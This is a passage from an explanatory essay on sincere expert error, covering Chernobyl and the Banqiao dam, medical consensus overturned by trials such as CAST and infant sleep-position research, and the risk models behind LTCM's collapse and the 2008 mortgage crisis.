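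INSAG traced the accident to a poor "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, meaning that people at every level, from ministries to control rooms, failed to put safety first. The term is so broad that almost any accident could count as evidence of it. More usefully, the commission found that bonuses and penalties at most plants encouraged staff to favour production over safety, and that the regulator belonged to the same state apparatus that built the plants and sold the power. Experts at the Kurchatov Institute later admitted that years of running military reactors without an accident had wrongly convinced them that correct instructions were enough to keep a reactor safe.

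### How many people died

Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within a few months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, many after drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. Doctors can usually treat this cancer, and few of these patients had died of it by 2005.

Estimates of the eventual death toll differ much more. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, expected up to 4,000 deaths from radiation among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues estimated in 2006 that the accident would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace published a figure of about 93,000 the same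 year.

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how many people each one covers and what it assumes about the risk from small doses. Suppose a million people each receive 10 millisieverts, roughly the dose from one CT scan of the abdomen. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert and falls in proportion to the dose, 500 of them will die as a result. About 200,000 of the million will die of cancer anyway, so researchers can't find the extra 500 by counting deaths, even after forty years. Most of the deaths Chernobyl may have caused are as hard to trace as deaths from slightly wrong medical advice, even though the explosion itself was obvious within seconds.

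### The Banqiao dam

The collapse of the Banqiao dam in central China in August 1975 killed far more people than most estimates for Chernobyl. Engineers had completed the clay dam in 1952 to control floods on a tributary of the Huai River. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Dam Failure Case Study Banqiao Dam China 1975*, they designed it for 530 millimetres of rain in three days, which they expected once in 1,000 years. Typhoon Nina brought much more rain than that.

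A dam can meet a storm that exceeds its design without anyone having made an error. A dam that can withstand anything up to a one-in-1,000-year storm still has about a 2.3 per cent chance of meeting a worse one in 23 years (1 − 0.999²³), so a country with 100 such dams in separate places should expect to lose two or three in that time. Engineers also can't be sure how often such a storm occurs, because they have to extrapolate from rainfall records that usually cover a few decades. If nobody had objected to the design, the collapse might have been largely bad luck.

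Chen Xing, a hydrologist who worked on the Banqiao dam, recommended 12 sluice gates to let floodwater out, but the builders installed only five, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Reflections on Banqiao*. An account from San José State University gives the same numbers for "the largest reservoir on the plains", which may be a different dam, and adds that critics called Chen too conservative and that officials removed him. A new party official brought him back in 1961 to deal with problems in the water system, but Chen lost his position again after criticising parts of the Great Leap Forward.

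His broader objection was that storing so much water on the plains would raise the water table and ruin farmland, so he had not predicted this disaster. But he had wanted a wider margin for error, which would probably have helped, because the dam gave way when the water was only about 30 centimetres above its top. Silt had partly blocked the five gates and might have blocked some of the seven extra ones too, but those seven would still have let out a great deal of water.

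The storm also cut communications with the dam. On 6 August, officials refused a request to release more water because land downstream was already flooding. They agreed the next day, but their telegrams never arrived, and the dam failed in the early hours of 8 August. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials puts the toll at tens of thousands killed by the flood and more than 100,000 by the hunger and disease that followed. The Chemical Engineer gives an estimate of 230,000 drowned.

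## How harmful medical consensus lasted, and how trials ended it

Medicine is where careful experiment has the best chance of catching sincere expert errors, because doctors treat thousands of people with the same condition. They can give a drug to half of them and a placebo to the rest, then count the deaths. A dam fails only once, so engineers have to argue about the cause. Trials have caught some very large medical errors, though often late, and one of the worst errors ended without a trial.

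### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat can set off a fatal loss of rhythm, so in the 1980s doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well, and doctors prescribed both drugs even to patients with no symptoms.

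The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this reasoning in 1987. By March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had joined. Doctors first tried the drugs on each of them, and 1,727 patients whose extra beats subsided went on to the main trial. Researchers then chose at random who would get an active drug and who would get a placebo. After an average of ten months, these were the results for encainide and flecainide:

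| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial after about 34 extra deaths.

The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Relying on one is safe only if changing the surrogate changes the real outcome and the treatment does no separate harm. Extra beats may be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them would not repair the damage. The drugs also did harm in a way the researchers could not explain. Every patient in the main trial, including the 56 who died, had responded well by the usual measure, so a doctor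 who checked only heartbeats would have counted the drug a success in all of them.

Doctors would not have corrected the mistake from their own experience treating patients. Over ten months, a doctor with 20 such patients could expect one or two deaths if they took the drugs, and none or one if they did not. Heart patients often die anyway, so nobody could have noticed the difference without adding up hundreds of cases.

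There had been an earlier warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a 1980 British trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, nine people on the drug and one on the placebo had died. The researchers put the deaths down to chance. They called the drug effective because, among the patients they could still examine, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The drug's maker then dropped it for commercial reasons, and the researchers did not publish the results until 1993.

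The number of people the drugs killed outside trials is uncertain. In *Deadly Medicine* (1995), the journalist Thomas Moore estimated that it was in the tens of thousands. At the rate in CAST, the drugs would have caused about 4,600 extra deaths in ten months among 100,000 similar patients, but many people who took them were unlike the patients in the trial.

The consensus may not have been wholly sincere either. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that drug company funding badly biased the research behind the consensus. Most of the doctors who prescribed the drugs could still have believed in them. Randomized trials exposed the error without anyone having to determine who had been honest.

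The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but had to stop in 1992 because it also increased deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later applied CAST's findings too broadly and avoided flecainide in patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

### Babies who slept on their fronts

In the 1940s most books on infant care recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs or sides. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, the best known of them, recommended the back in 1955 and the front in 1956. Spock wrote that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flat spot on one side of its head. Other writers repeated his reasons or added their own. Babies also sleep longer on their fronts, which parents could see within days.

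*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with the evidence available at the time. By 1944 a New York pathologist, Abramson, had noticed that two-thirds of babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, and health officials campaigned against front sleeping. The campaign ended soon after a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets and found that they still got enough oxygen. He also objected that talk of suffocation made grieving parents feel guilty.

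To find out when doctors could have known better, Gilbert and colleagues added the studies in order of publication and recalculated the combined result after each one. By 1970, two studies had compared babies who had died with babies who had not. Their combined odds ratio for front sleeping versus back sleeping was 2.93, which for a rare event means roughly three times the risk. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the increase in risk might have been small.

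But nobody combined the two studies. One of the researchers doubted his own result because it depended on which record of the baby's position he used. Others collected data during the 1970s but did not publish them until 1986 or later. Meanwhile, sudden infant deaths were rising, and British experts thought the rise came from doctors using a new name for deaths they had once blamed on breathing illnesses.

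The advice also helped to conceal its own harm. Families who follow health advice tend to have healthier babies to begin with, which Gilbert and colleagues call the "healthy adopter" effect. Suppose front sleeping triples every baby's risk. Among 80,000 low-risk babies, 1 in 1,000 dies on its back and 3 in 1,000 on their fronts. Among 20,000 high-risk babies, the figures are 3 and 9. Suppose also that 80 per cent of low-risk families follow the official advice but only 20 per cent of high-risk families do:

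| Official advice | Deaths per 1,000 on fronts | Deaths per 1,000 on backs | Apparent risk of front sleeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 times |
| Back | 6.0 | 1.1 | 5.4 times |

The danger is the same in both rows, but it looks much smaller while doctors recommend the practice. In the real studies, the odds ratio likewise rose from 2.95 before the advice changed to 6.91 afterwards, though parents' faulty memories may explain some of the difference.

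Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991, after new studies of babies who had died. Sudden infant deaths fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries as parents stopped putting babies on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the earlier advice to do so led to about 11,000 extra infant deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, assuming that without it the death rate would have matched the rate in the year after the campaign. They estimate at least 50,000 extra deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

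The researchers call the first figure crude, and it could include deaths with other causes. The date of 1970 is also debatable, because when they compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the result was not statistically significant until 1986. A cautious committee in 1970 might reasonably have asked for one more study, but the advice could still have changed many years sooner than it did. An AI adviser could have combined the two existing studies in minutes if someone had asked it to check advice that nearly every expert thought sensible.

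### Too much oxygen, then too little

In February 1941 a Boston paediatrician examined a three-month-old girl, born prematurely, and realised she could not see. Other cases soon followed. Scar tissue had formed behind the lenses of the babies' eyes, a condition doctors named retrolental fibroplasia. By 1953 about 10,000 children had gone blind from it, 7,000 of them in the United States.

The cause was the oxygen meant to protect them. Nurses had long given oxygen to premature babies who turned blue, and it plainly helped. In 1942 researchers reported that babies could be short of oxygen without turning blue, which might explain why so many premature babies had brain damage. That year a team in Detroit put 28 healthy premature babies in air that was 70 per cent oxygen, and 23 of them began to breathe more regularly. *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, a history by the paediatrician William Silverman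 republished on Neonatology on the Web, quotes the team's warning that they had no proof this was better for the babies. After the war, manufacturers built incubators that could keep oxygen levels high, and hospitals gave extra oxygen for weeks to babies who seemed well.

Doctors proposed more than 50 other causes, and some of their treatments did harm. Silverman helped treat 31 babies with early signs of the disease with a hormone called ACTH, and 25 went home with normal eyes. At another hospital, six of seven untreated babies went blind. Silverman recalls in *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* that ACTH seemed to be the cure. But in a randomised trial at his hospital, about a third of the treated babies went blind, compared with a fifth of the others, and more of the treated babies died. About three-quarters of babies with early signs recover without treatment, so the hormone had probably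 done little for the first 31.

In 1951 Kate Campbell, a doctor in Melbourne, published a report that the disease was common where hospitals used oxygen freely and rare where they used it sparingly. A small trial in Washington also suggested that oxygen was the cause, even though some nurses, convinced that the babies would die without it, secretly turned the oxygen on at night. In 1953 the leading American specialists met to plan a larger trial. A minority thought it immoral to give any more babies the usual dose, while others feared that giving less would kill them.

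Their compromise put only 68 babies on routine oxygen and twice as many on reduced oxygen. After three months the death rates looked similar, and every later baby received reduced oxygen. Of the babies whose eyes doctors could follow up, 23 per cent in the routine group had scarring, compared with 7 per cent in the reduced group. Hospitals changed their practice within a year of the announcement in September 1954, and the epidemic ended.

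The trial provided strong evidence about eye damage but weak evidence about survival. Only 68 babies received routine oxygen, so the researchers could easily have missed a five-point rise in deaths among those given less. They had also enrolled only babies who survived their first 48 hours, the period when lack of oxygen is most likely to kill. Harry Gordon, another doctor, pointed this out, but few people listened. Health departments told hospitals to keep oxygen below 40 per cent, although the trial had found no safe concentration and had linked the eye disease to how long babies received oxygen. Lawsuits over blindness gave doctors another reason to follow the limit.

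Five years later, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital compared small babies born there in 1944–48, when the hospital used oxygen freely, with those born in 1954–58. Deaths in the first week had risen from 8 to 13 per cent, according to Neonatology on the Web. A British study of children born prematurely found that those who had received oxygen for longer were more often blind but less often had a form of cerebral palsy.

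In 1973 the physiologist Kenneth Cross estimated how many deaths restricting oxygen may have caused in England and Wales. Deaths on the day of birth had been falling along a smooth curve until hospitals restricted oxygen, after which they stayed above that curve. Cross counted just over 700 extra deaths a year. Blindness from the disease had fallen from about 50 cases a year, so he reckoned that some 16 babies may have died for each child whose sight was saved. If the excess lasted for ten years, about 7,000 babies died.

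An estimate like this assumes the old curve would have continued, which nobody can prove. The excess did not appear in deaths later in the first week, which fits Gordon's warning. Bolton and Cross (1974), in *FURTHER OBSERVATIONS ON COST OF PREVENTING RETROLENTAL FIBROPLASIA*, found that in New York the excess appeared only in babies of low birth weight, which also fits the warning.

Hospitals relaxed the rule in the mid-1960s, once doctors could measure the oxygen in a baby's blood and saw that 40 per cent oxygen was often too little. The best level is still unknown. Trials have since compared two target ranges for blood oxygen, and *New Aspects on the Treatment of Retinopathy of Prematurity* reports that more babies died in the lower range.

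### Hormone therapy

Doctors still disagree about whether they overcorrected on hormone therapy for the menopause. In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). It relieved hot flushes and was also supposed to prevent heart disease and dementia. Women who took hormones did have less heart disease, but they also tended to be richer and healthier, which could explain the difference.

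The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned more than 26,000 women to hormones or a placebo. In 2002 its researchers reported that women taking the combined hormone pill had more breast cancer, strokes and blood clots. The extra risk was small, about eight more cases of breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women, but prescriptions fell sharply. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on the drugs' labels.

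Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025) notes that the women in the trial were 63 on average. Most women who want relief from hot flushes are about ten years younger. In 2007 the trial's researchers divided the results by time since menopause. Among women at least 20 years past menopause, heart disease was 28 per cent more common with hormones. Among those less than ten years past it, heart disease was 24 per cent less common with hormones, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

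In November 2025 the FDA began removing the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from menopausal hormone therapy. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining for products that contain only oestrogen, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*. The agency says fear kept millions of women from a useful treatment. Perrone (2025), in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, reports that some doctors thought the decision process was flawed. JoAnn Manson, one of the trial's lead researchers, hopes people will now pay more attention to how the findings differ by age.

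The original result still seems sound for the question the trial was designed to answer, which was whether older women should take hormones to prevent chronic disease. In their 2013 overview, Manson and her colleagues still advised against this use. If there was a mistake, it was applying that answer to younger women who wanted relief from symptoms.

### How often trials overturn established practice

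In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) count as a reversal any case where a trial found an established practice no better than an older or simpler one. They read every original article in two leading journals from 2003 to 2017 and in a third from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials, of which 1,644 tested something doctors already did. The 396 reversals are 13 per cent of all the trials and 24 per cent of those that tested existing practice.

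Hospitals used to give stroke patients thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those with stockings and 10.5 per cent of those without had clots, but the stockings caused more skin damage and other problems. Most reversals are like this one, in that the practice wastes money and does modest harm, and very few resemble CAST.

A quarter may overstate how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and editors of famous journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established even if few doctors used it. They found systematic reviews that confirmed 53 per cent of the reversals and reviews that were inconclusive on 28 per cent, but found no review for the rest. In cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional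 analysis of high-impact oncology* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 per cent. Even that lower rate would mean that trained people who see patients every day often can't tell whether a treatment works.

### Which plans a trial could test

A trial needs many similar cases, and the number rises steeply when the harm is rare. If a drug doubles deaths from 3 to 6 in 100, about 1,500 patients give researchers a good chance of detecting it. If it doubles them from 2 to 4 in 1,000, they need about 23,500. *Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants* calculates that comparing the safety of side and back sleeping would take more than 76,000 infants. A trial of front sleeping would now also be unethical, since researchers would have to put babies in a position they believe is dangerous.

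It also needs a comparison group and an outcome that arrives soon enough to act on. Some national policies meet all three conditions. In 1997, Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school, and the government chose at random which of 506 villages would start first. Researchers could compare school attendance in the two groups of villages before the second group joined.

China could have tested close planting even more easily, because it had millions of similar fields and would have had an answer at the next harvest. Sri Lanka could have tried farming without chemical fertiliser in a few districts for a season. A trial of the one-child policy across counties would have revealed forced abortions and missing girls within a few years, but not the effects of an ageing population. Reactors like Chernobyl's can't be tested this way, because there are too few of them and a trial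 would mean waiting for explosions. Engineers can still test the parts, as the physicists at Ignalina did when they measured what the control rods actually did.

Some harms appear only when everyone adopts a plan. A trial in which one village gives up too much grain will look harmless because its neighbours can feed it, but if every village does the same, none has any to spare. Staged deployment of AI has the same limitation, because watching a system advise a hundred clinics can't show what happens when every clinic relies on it.

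The people who count a trial's results must also have no reason to falsify them. CAST's placebo kept patients from knowing who was getting the drug. The Chinese officials who faked record harvests could have faked trial results in the same way.

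## Did the experts behind Long-Term Capital Management and the 2008 crisis believe their models?

Traders can check prices every day, but a strategy that earns a little almost every month and loses everything once in twenty years will look excellent most of the time. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, earned its investors about 40 per cent in both 1995 and 1996 and nearly 20 per cent in 1997. In September 1998 fourteen banks and securities firms had to rescue it. Ten years later, mortgage securities that rating agencies had graded as almost riskless crippled some of the world's largest financial firms. Both times, experts had used mathematical models that greatly underestimated the risk. LTCM's partners seem to have believed their models, but it is much less clear what the experts behind the mortgage securities believed.

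### Small profits and large debts

The fund's two Nobel laureates, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, had won the 1997 economics prize for their work on pricing options. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) credits the investment strategy to them and to famous Wall Street traders.

Many of the fund's trades were bets that two similar prices would move closer together. Suppose two government bonds will each pay $100 on the same day, but one costs $95.00 because it is easier to resell, and the other costs $94.50. A trader buys the cheaper bond, borrows the more expensive one and sells it. When both bonds pay out, he is 50 cents ahead whatever interest rates have done. If the gap widens to $1.50 before then, he has lost a dollar on paper, and his lenders can demand more security for their money. He may then run out of cash before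 the bonds pay out, even if he was right about where the two prices would end up.

Fifty cents on a $94.50 bond is about half a per cent, so the fund borrowed heavily to make such profits worthwhile. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) found that the fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, was more than 25 at the start of 1998. Most hedge funds that reported to regulators had a ratio below two.

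The table follows a fund that starts with $4 of its own money and $96 of debt:

| Fall in the value of its assets | Capital left | Leverage | Assets it must sell to return to 25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | 25 | None |
| 1% | $3 | 33 | $24 |
| 2% | $2 | 49 | $48 |
| 3% | $1 | 97 | $72 |
| 4% | Nothing | Ruined | |

In the last row, a fund without debt would lose 4 per cent of its capital, while the indebted fund loses all of its capital. After a fall of only 1 per cent, the indebted fund already has to sell about a quarter of what it owns, and selling that much can push prices down further.

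### What value at risk left out

Financial firms commonly estimate their risk with value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a fund's one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The measure does not show how much more the fund could lose on that day.

Value at risk depends heavily on whether the fund's trades lose money together. For n trades of equal size whose daily results follow a bell curve:

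value at risk = 2.33 × s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Here s is the standard deviation of one trade's daily result, meaning roughly its typical daily swing. The correlation ρ is 0 if the trades are unrelated and 1 if they always move together, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds one time in a hundred. With 100 trades that each typically swing by $1 million, the formula gives:

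| Correlation | Value at risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | $23 million |
| 0.1 | $77 million |
| 0.5 | $165 million |
| 1 | $233 million |

A risk manager who assumes her trades are uncorrelated when their true correlation is 0.5 will underestimate the danger about sevenfold, even if she is right about each trade. Risk managers usually estimate correlations from recent prices, which in calm years may show little of what happens in a panic.

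LTCM had more than 60,000 trades on its books, in North America, Europe and Asia. The firm maintained that the fund was about as risky as an investment in the S&P 500 share index made without borrowed money, and that its returns were almost unrelated to those of shares. But the President's Working Group found that most of the variety in the fund's trades was superficial. All over the world, the fund was betting that investors would soon demand less extra return for holding assets that were risky or hard to sell.

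### Five weeks in 1998

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors sold whatever seemed risky and bought the safest government bonds, so the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider in many markets at once. Correlations between markets rise in a crisis partly because investors react to the same fear and partly because indebted firms have to sell good assets to cover losses on bad ones. Those sales spread the losses to markets that had nothing to do with Russia.

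In August the fund lost $1.8 billion, 44 per cent of its $4.1 billion in capital at the end of July but only about 1.4 per cent of its assets. Some of the loss probably came from contracts not counted among those assets. In September it lost much more, and its positions were so large that it could not sell them quickly without driving prices further against itself.

By 21 September the fund was in danger of missing payments due at the end of the month. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together, and on 23 September fourteen of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund, which left the owners with a stake worth about $400 million. The creditors were protecting themselves, since LTCM estimated that its default would cost its 17 largest trading partners a total of $3 billion to $5 billion.

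The partners' conduct suggests they believed their models. At the end of 1997 they returned $2.7 billion to investors without shrinking their positions, raising the fund's leverage from about 17 to about 27. They had a lot of their own money in the fund and lost most of it. They also had a selfish reason to borrow, because more debt meant higher returns and fees on each dollar of capital, but the fees would not have made up for losing their savings.

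The fund's creditors had less excuse than its partners. Many admired the partners and wanted the business, so they accepted accounts that revealed little about the fund's risks. About 75 firms lent to the fund against securities and about 50 traded derivatives with it, but each saw only its own dealings. Regulators did not add up these dealings either. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by Congress's General Accounting Office, criticised regulators for watching individual firms and markets but not the connections between them.

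The Working Group also noted that the five largest American investment banks had an average leverage ratio of 27 to 1 at the end of 1998, about the same as LTCM's at the start of that year. It recommended more disclosure and more careful lending, but no direct limit on borrowing.

### How risky mortgages became top-rated securities

A bank can turn risky loans into apparently safe securities by pooling them and ranking the investors by who takes losses first. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds that each pay $1 and have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. The bank pools them and sells two claims, called tranches. The junior tranche pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche pays nothing only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the bonds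 always default together, it fails 10 per cent of the time and is no safer than either bond alone.

A security made this way from many loans or bonds is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Investors bought CDOs largely because of their grades from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. About 60 per cent of such pooled products received the top grade, AAA, compared with less than 1 per cent of company bonds.

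To grade a CDO, an agency needed to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician, found a formula for this in the late 1980s, and David Li, who had trained as an actuary, later generalised the method. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces Li's idea to actuaries pricing pensions for married couples. People are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse, so the actuaries needed to combine two life expectancies into one joint probability. A function that does this is called a copula, and a Gaussian copula does it with a bell curve.

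Vasicek's formula applies to a large pool of similar loans:

chance that more than a share x default = 1 − N[(√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ]

Here p is the chance that any one loan defaults, and ρ is the correlation between the borrowers' fortunes. N(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and N⁻¹ turns a share back into standard deviations. If p is 5 per cent and x is 20 per cent, N⁻¹(p) is −1.645 and N⁻¹(x) is −0.842. With a correlation of 0.30, the expression in square brackets is:

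(0.837 × −0.842 + 1.645) / 0.548 = 1.72

About 4.3 per cent of a bell curve lies above 1.72, so that is the chance that more than a fifth of the loans default. With a correlation of 0.05, the expression comes to 3.69 and the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. We can understand the difference by imagining that each borrower depends partly on the economy and partly on luck. At the higher correlation, a fifth of the borrowers default when the economy is 1.72 standard deviations worse than average, while at the lower one it has to be 3.69 standard deviations worse.

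The table gives the chance that more than 20 per cent of the loans default:

| Correlation | Each loan has a 5% chance of default | Each loan has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 15% |

The average number of defaults is the same throughout each column. An investor whose tranche is safe until a fifth of the loans default might accept what looks like a one in 10,000 risk of loss when the real risk is about one in 23. If each loan's risk of default is also twice the estimate, the investor's real risk is about one in seven.

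The agencies had little evidence for either number. When Standard & Poor's adopted a model of this kind in 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. Large-scale lending to people with poor credit was so new that almost all the default records came from years of rising house prices.

### How pooling twice magnified the errors

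Banks found it hard to sell the middle tranches of mortgage securities, so they pooled those tranches and divided the new pools into tranches again. Coval and colleagues simulated this with 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 per cent chance of default. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6 and 12 per cent and received the lowest investment-grade rating. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool at the same points. The new middle tranche was rated AAA, although it would start to lose money once two or three of the 40 pooled tranches failed completely.

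They then supposed that the true chance of default was 10 per cent instead of 5. Investors in an original middle tranche could expect to receive 8 per cent less, and those in the re-pooled middle tranche 50 per cent less. The original senior tranches lost almost nothing. The same error therefore did far more damage after a second round of pooling. The simulation also treated defaults in different pools as unrelated, whereas real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices.

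According to *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), by the forecaster Nate Silver, Standard & Poor's gave AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28 per cent defaulted, more than 200 times the estimate. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14 per cent of its AAA-rated tranches in CDOs of asset-backed securities, most of them based on mortgages or other household debts. Of 30 such AAA tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 fell to "junk", a grade that many pension funds may not buy.

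### Experts who trusted the formula and experts who didn't

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) put much of the blame on Li's formula. He wrote that people were making so much money with it that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, told Congress in October 2008 that the "whole intellectual edifice" of risk management had collapsed because people had fed the models only two decades of data, from a period of euphoria. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Greenspan had signed the Working Group's report on LTCM, so he had already seen one set of lenders fail to protect themselves.

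The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears found much less faith in the Gaussian copula among the people who worked with it. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) draws on 114 interviews and takes its title from one modeller's description of what a model is for ("P&L" means profit and loss). MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight specialist modellers before the crisis, five of whom gave an opinion of the formula. Four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth conceded that it underestimated extreme events.

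The modellers could see a fault in the formula whenever they used it. If it had been correct, a single correlation would have reproduced the market price of every tranche of a pool, because all the tranches depended on the same loans. Instead, they always had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. In May 2005, after General Motors and Ford lost their investment-grade ratings, on some days no correlation would reproduce the prices. Several hedge funds lost heavily, but banks kept using the formula.

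Traders' pay was one reason. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for $100 million and the model values it at $95 million. If the bank's accountants accept the model, he can report the $5 million profit at once and collect a bonus on it that year. Otherwise the bank may count only $500,000 of the profit each year, and he will probably have left long before the contract ends. Accountants and auditors preferred the model that everyone else used. Risk managers also used it to judge whether a trader had protected the bank against losses, so a trader who used a different model could look reckless.

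The formula had also become useful because it was so common. Traders at different banks negotiated in terms of the correlations it produced, and since most of the market used it to set prices, it was a good guide to the next day's prices. One modeller explained that a better model might lose money for years, because others would keep setting prices with the old one. J.P. Morgan, whose own staff had devised the standard version, adopted it internally only after its competitors had.

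Five modellers are a small sample, and the trouble in 2005 may have influenced their opinions. They also did not work on the products that ruined banks. MacKenzie and Spears report that the expert departments lost money in the crisis, but not enough to threaten their banks. The ruinous losses came from re-pooled mortgage securities, which other departments usually handled and rating agencies graded with simpler models. Citigroup lost $34 billion on them, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

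In those departments, many people did no analysis of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior manager at a firm that ran such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare. The agencies published their software, so bankers could adjust a pool until it got the rating they wanted. Two interviewees had used computer programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large AAA tranche. Since the highest yields usually come from the riskiest assets, they were in effect searching for risks the agencies' models had missed.

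Some agency staff had doubts too. Coval and colleagues quote an analyst who wrote in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the same agency hoped everyone would be rich and retired before the "house of cards" collapsed. But other staff seem to have been sincere. On a conference call in March 2007, Fitch was highly confident in a model that assumed house prices would keep rising. When asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period, Fitch said the model would break down completely. Its staff knew what would make their ratings worthless but thought it would not happen, as some Soviet engineers had thought about the fault in Chernobyl's control rods.

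### What the official inquiry found

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to establish the causes of the 2008 crisis, and in January 2011 its ten members split three ways. The six in the majority blamed people, not "computer models gone haywire". They thought bankers and regulators had ignored many warnings and could have prevented the crisis. They also accused financial firms and rating agencies of relying on models instead of judgement, and wrote that "risk management became risk justification". On that view, many firms used the models to defend a course they already wanted to take, as China's leaders may have done with Song Jian's population projections.

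Three dissenters thought the majority's list of causes was too long and too focused on America, since several European countries had housing bubbles and bank failures under different rules. They put more weight on mistaken beliefs. Many investors had assumed that house prices were unlikely to fall far, and that a slump in Nevada would not coincide with one in Florida. The three also thought that some firms had knowingly bet on housing, while others had paid too little attention to how exposed they were to it. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government policies that encouraged lending to people with poor credit. If he was right, the models mattered little, but government policy does not explain why banks kept so many of the resulting securities.

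In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked with pooled mortgages, to see whether they had expected a crash. Anyone who did had good reason to sell or rent. On average, the managers did neither in 2004–06, and some groups bought more property. A manager might have bought a family home despite expecting its price to fall, but the pattern makes it unlikely that many of them secretly expected a crash.

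People could think the formula crude and still be wrong about house prices in good faith. The modellers complained mainly about its mathematics, and knowing that an estimate is unreliable does not show whether the real danger is twice as great or 200 times as great. So Greenspan seems right that many people were sincerely mistaken about the housing market, and MacKenzie and Spears seem right that experts' trust was not what kept the formula in use. The bankers who searched the rating agencies' models for gaps, however, knew that a rating could hide a risk and sold the securities anyway.

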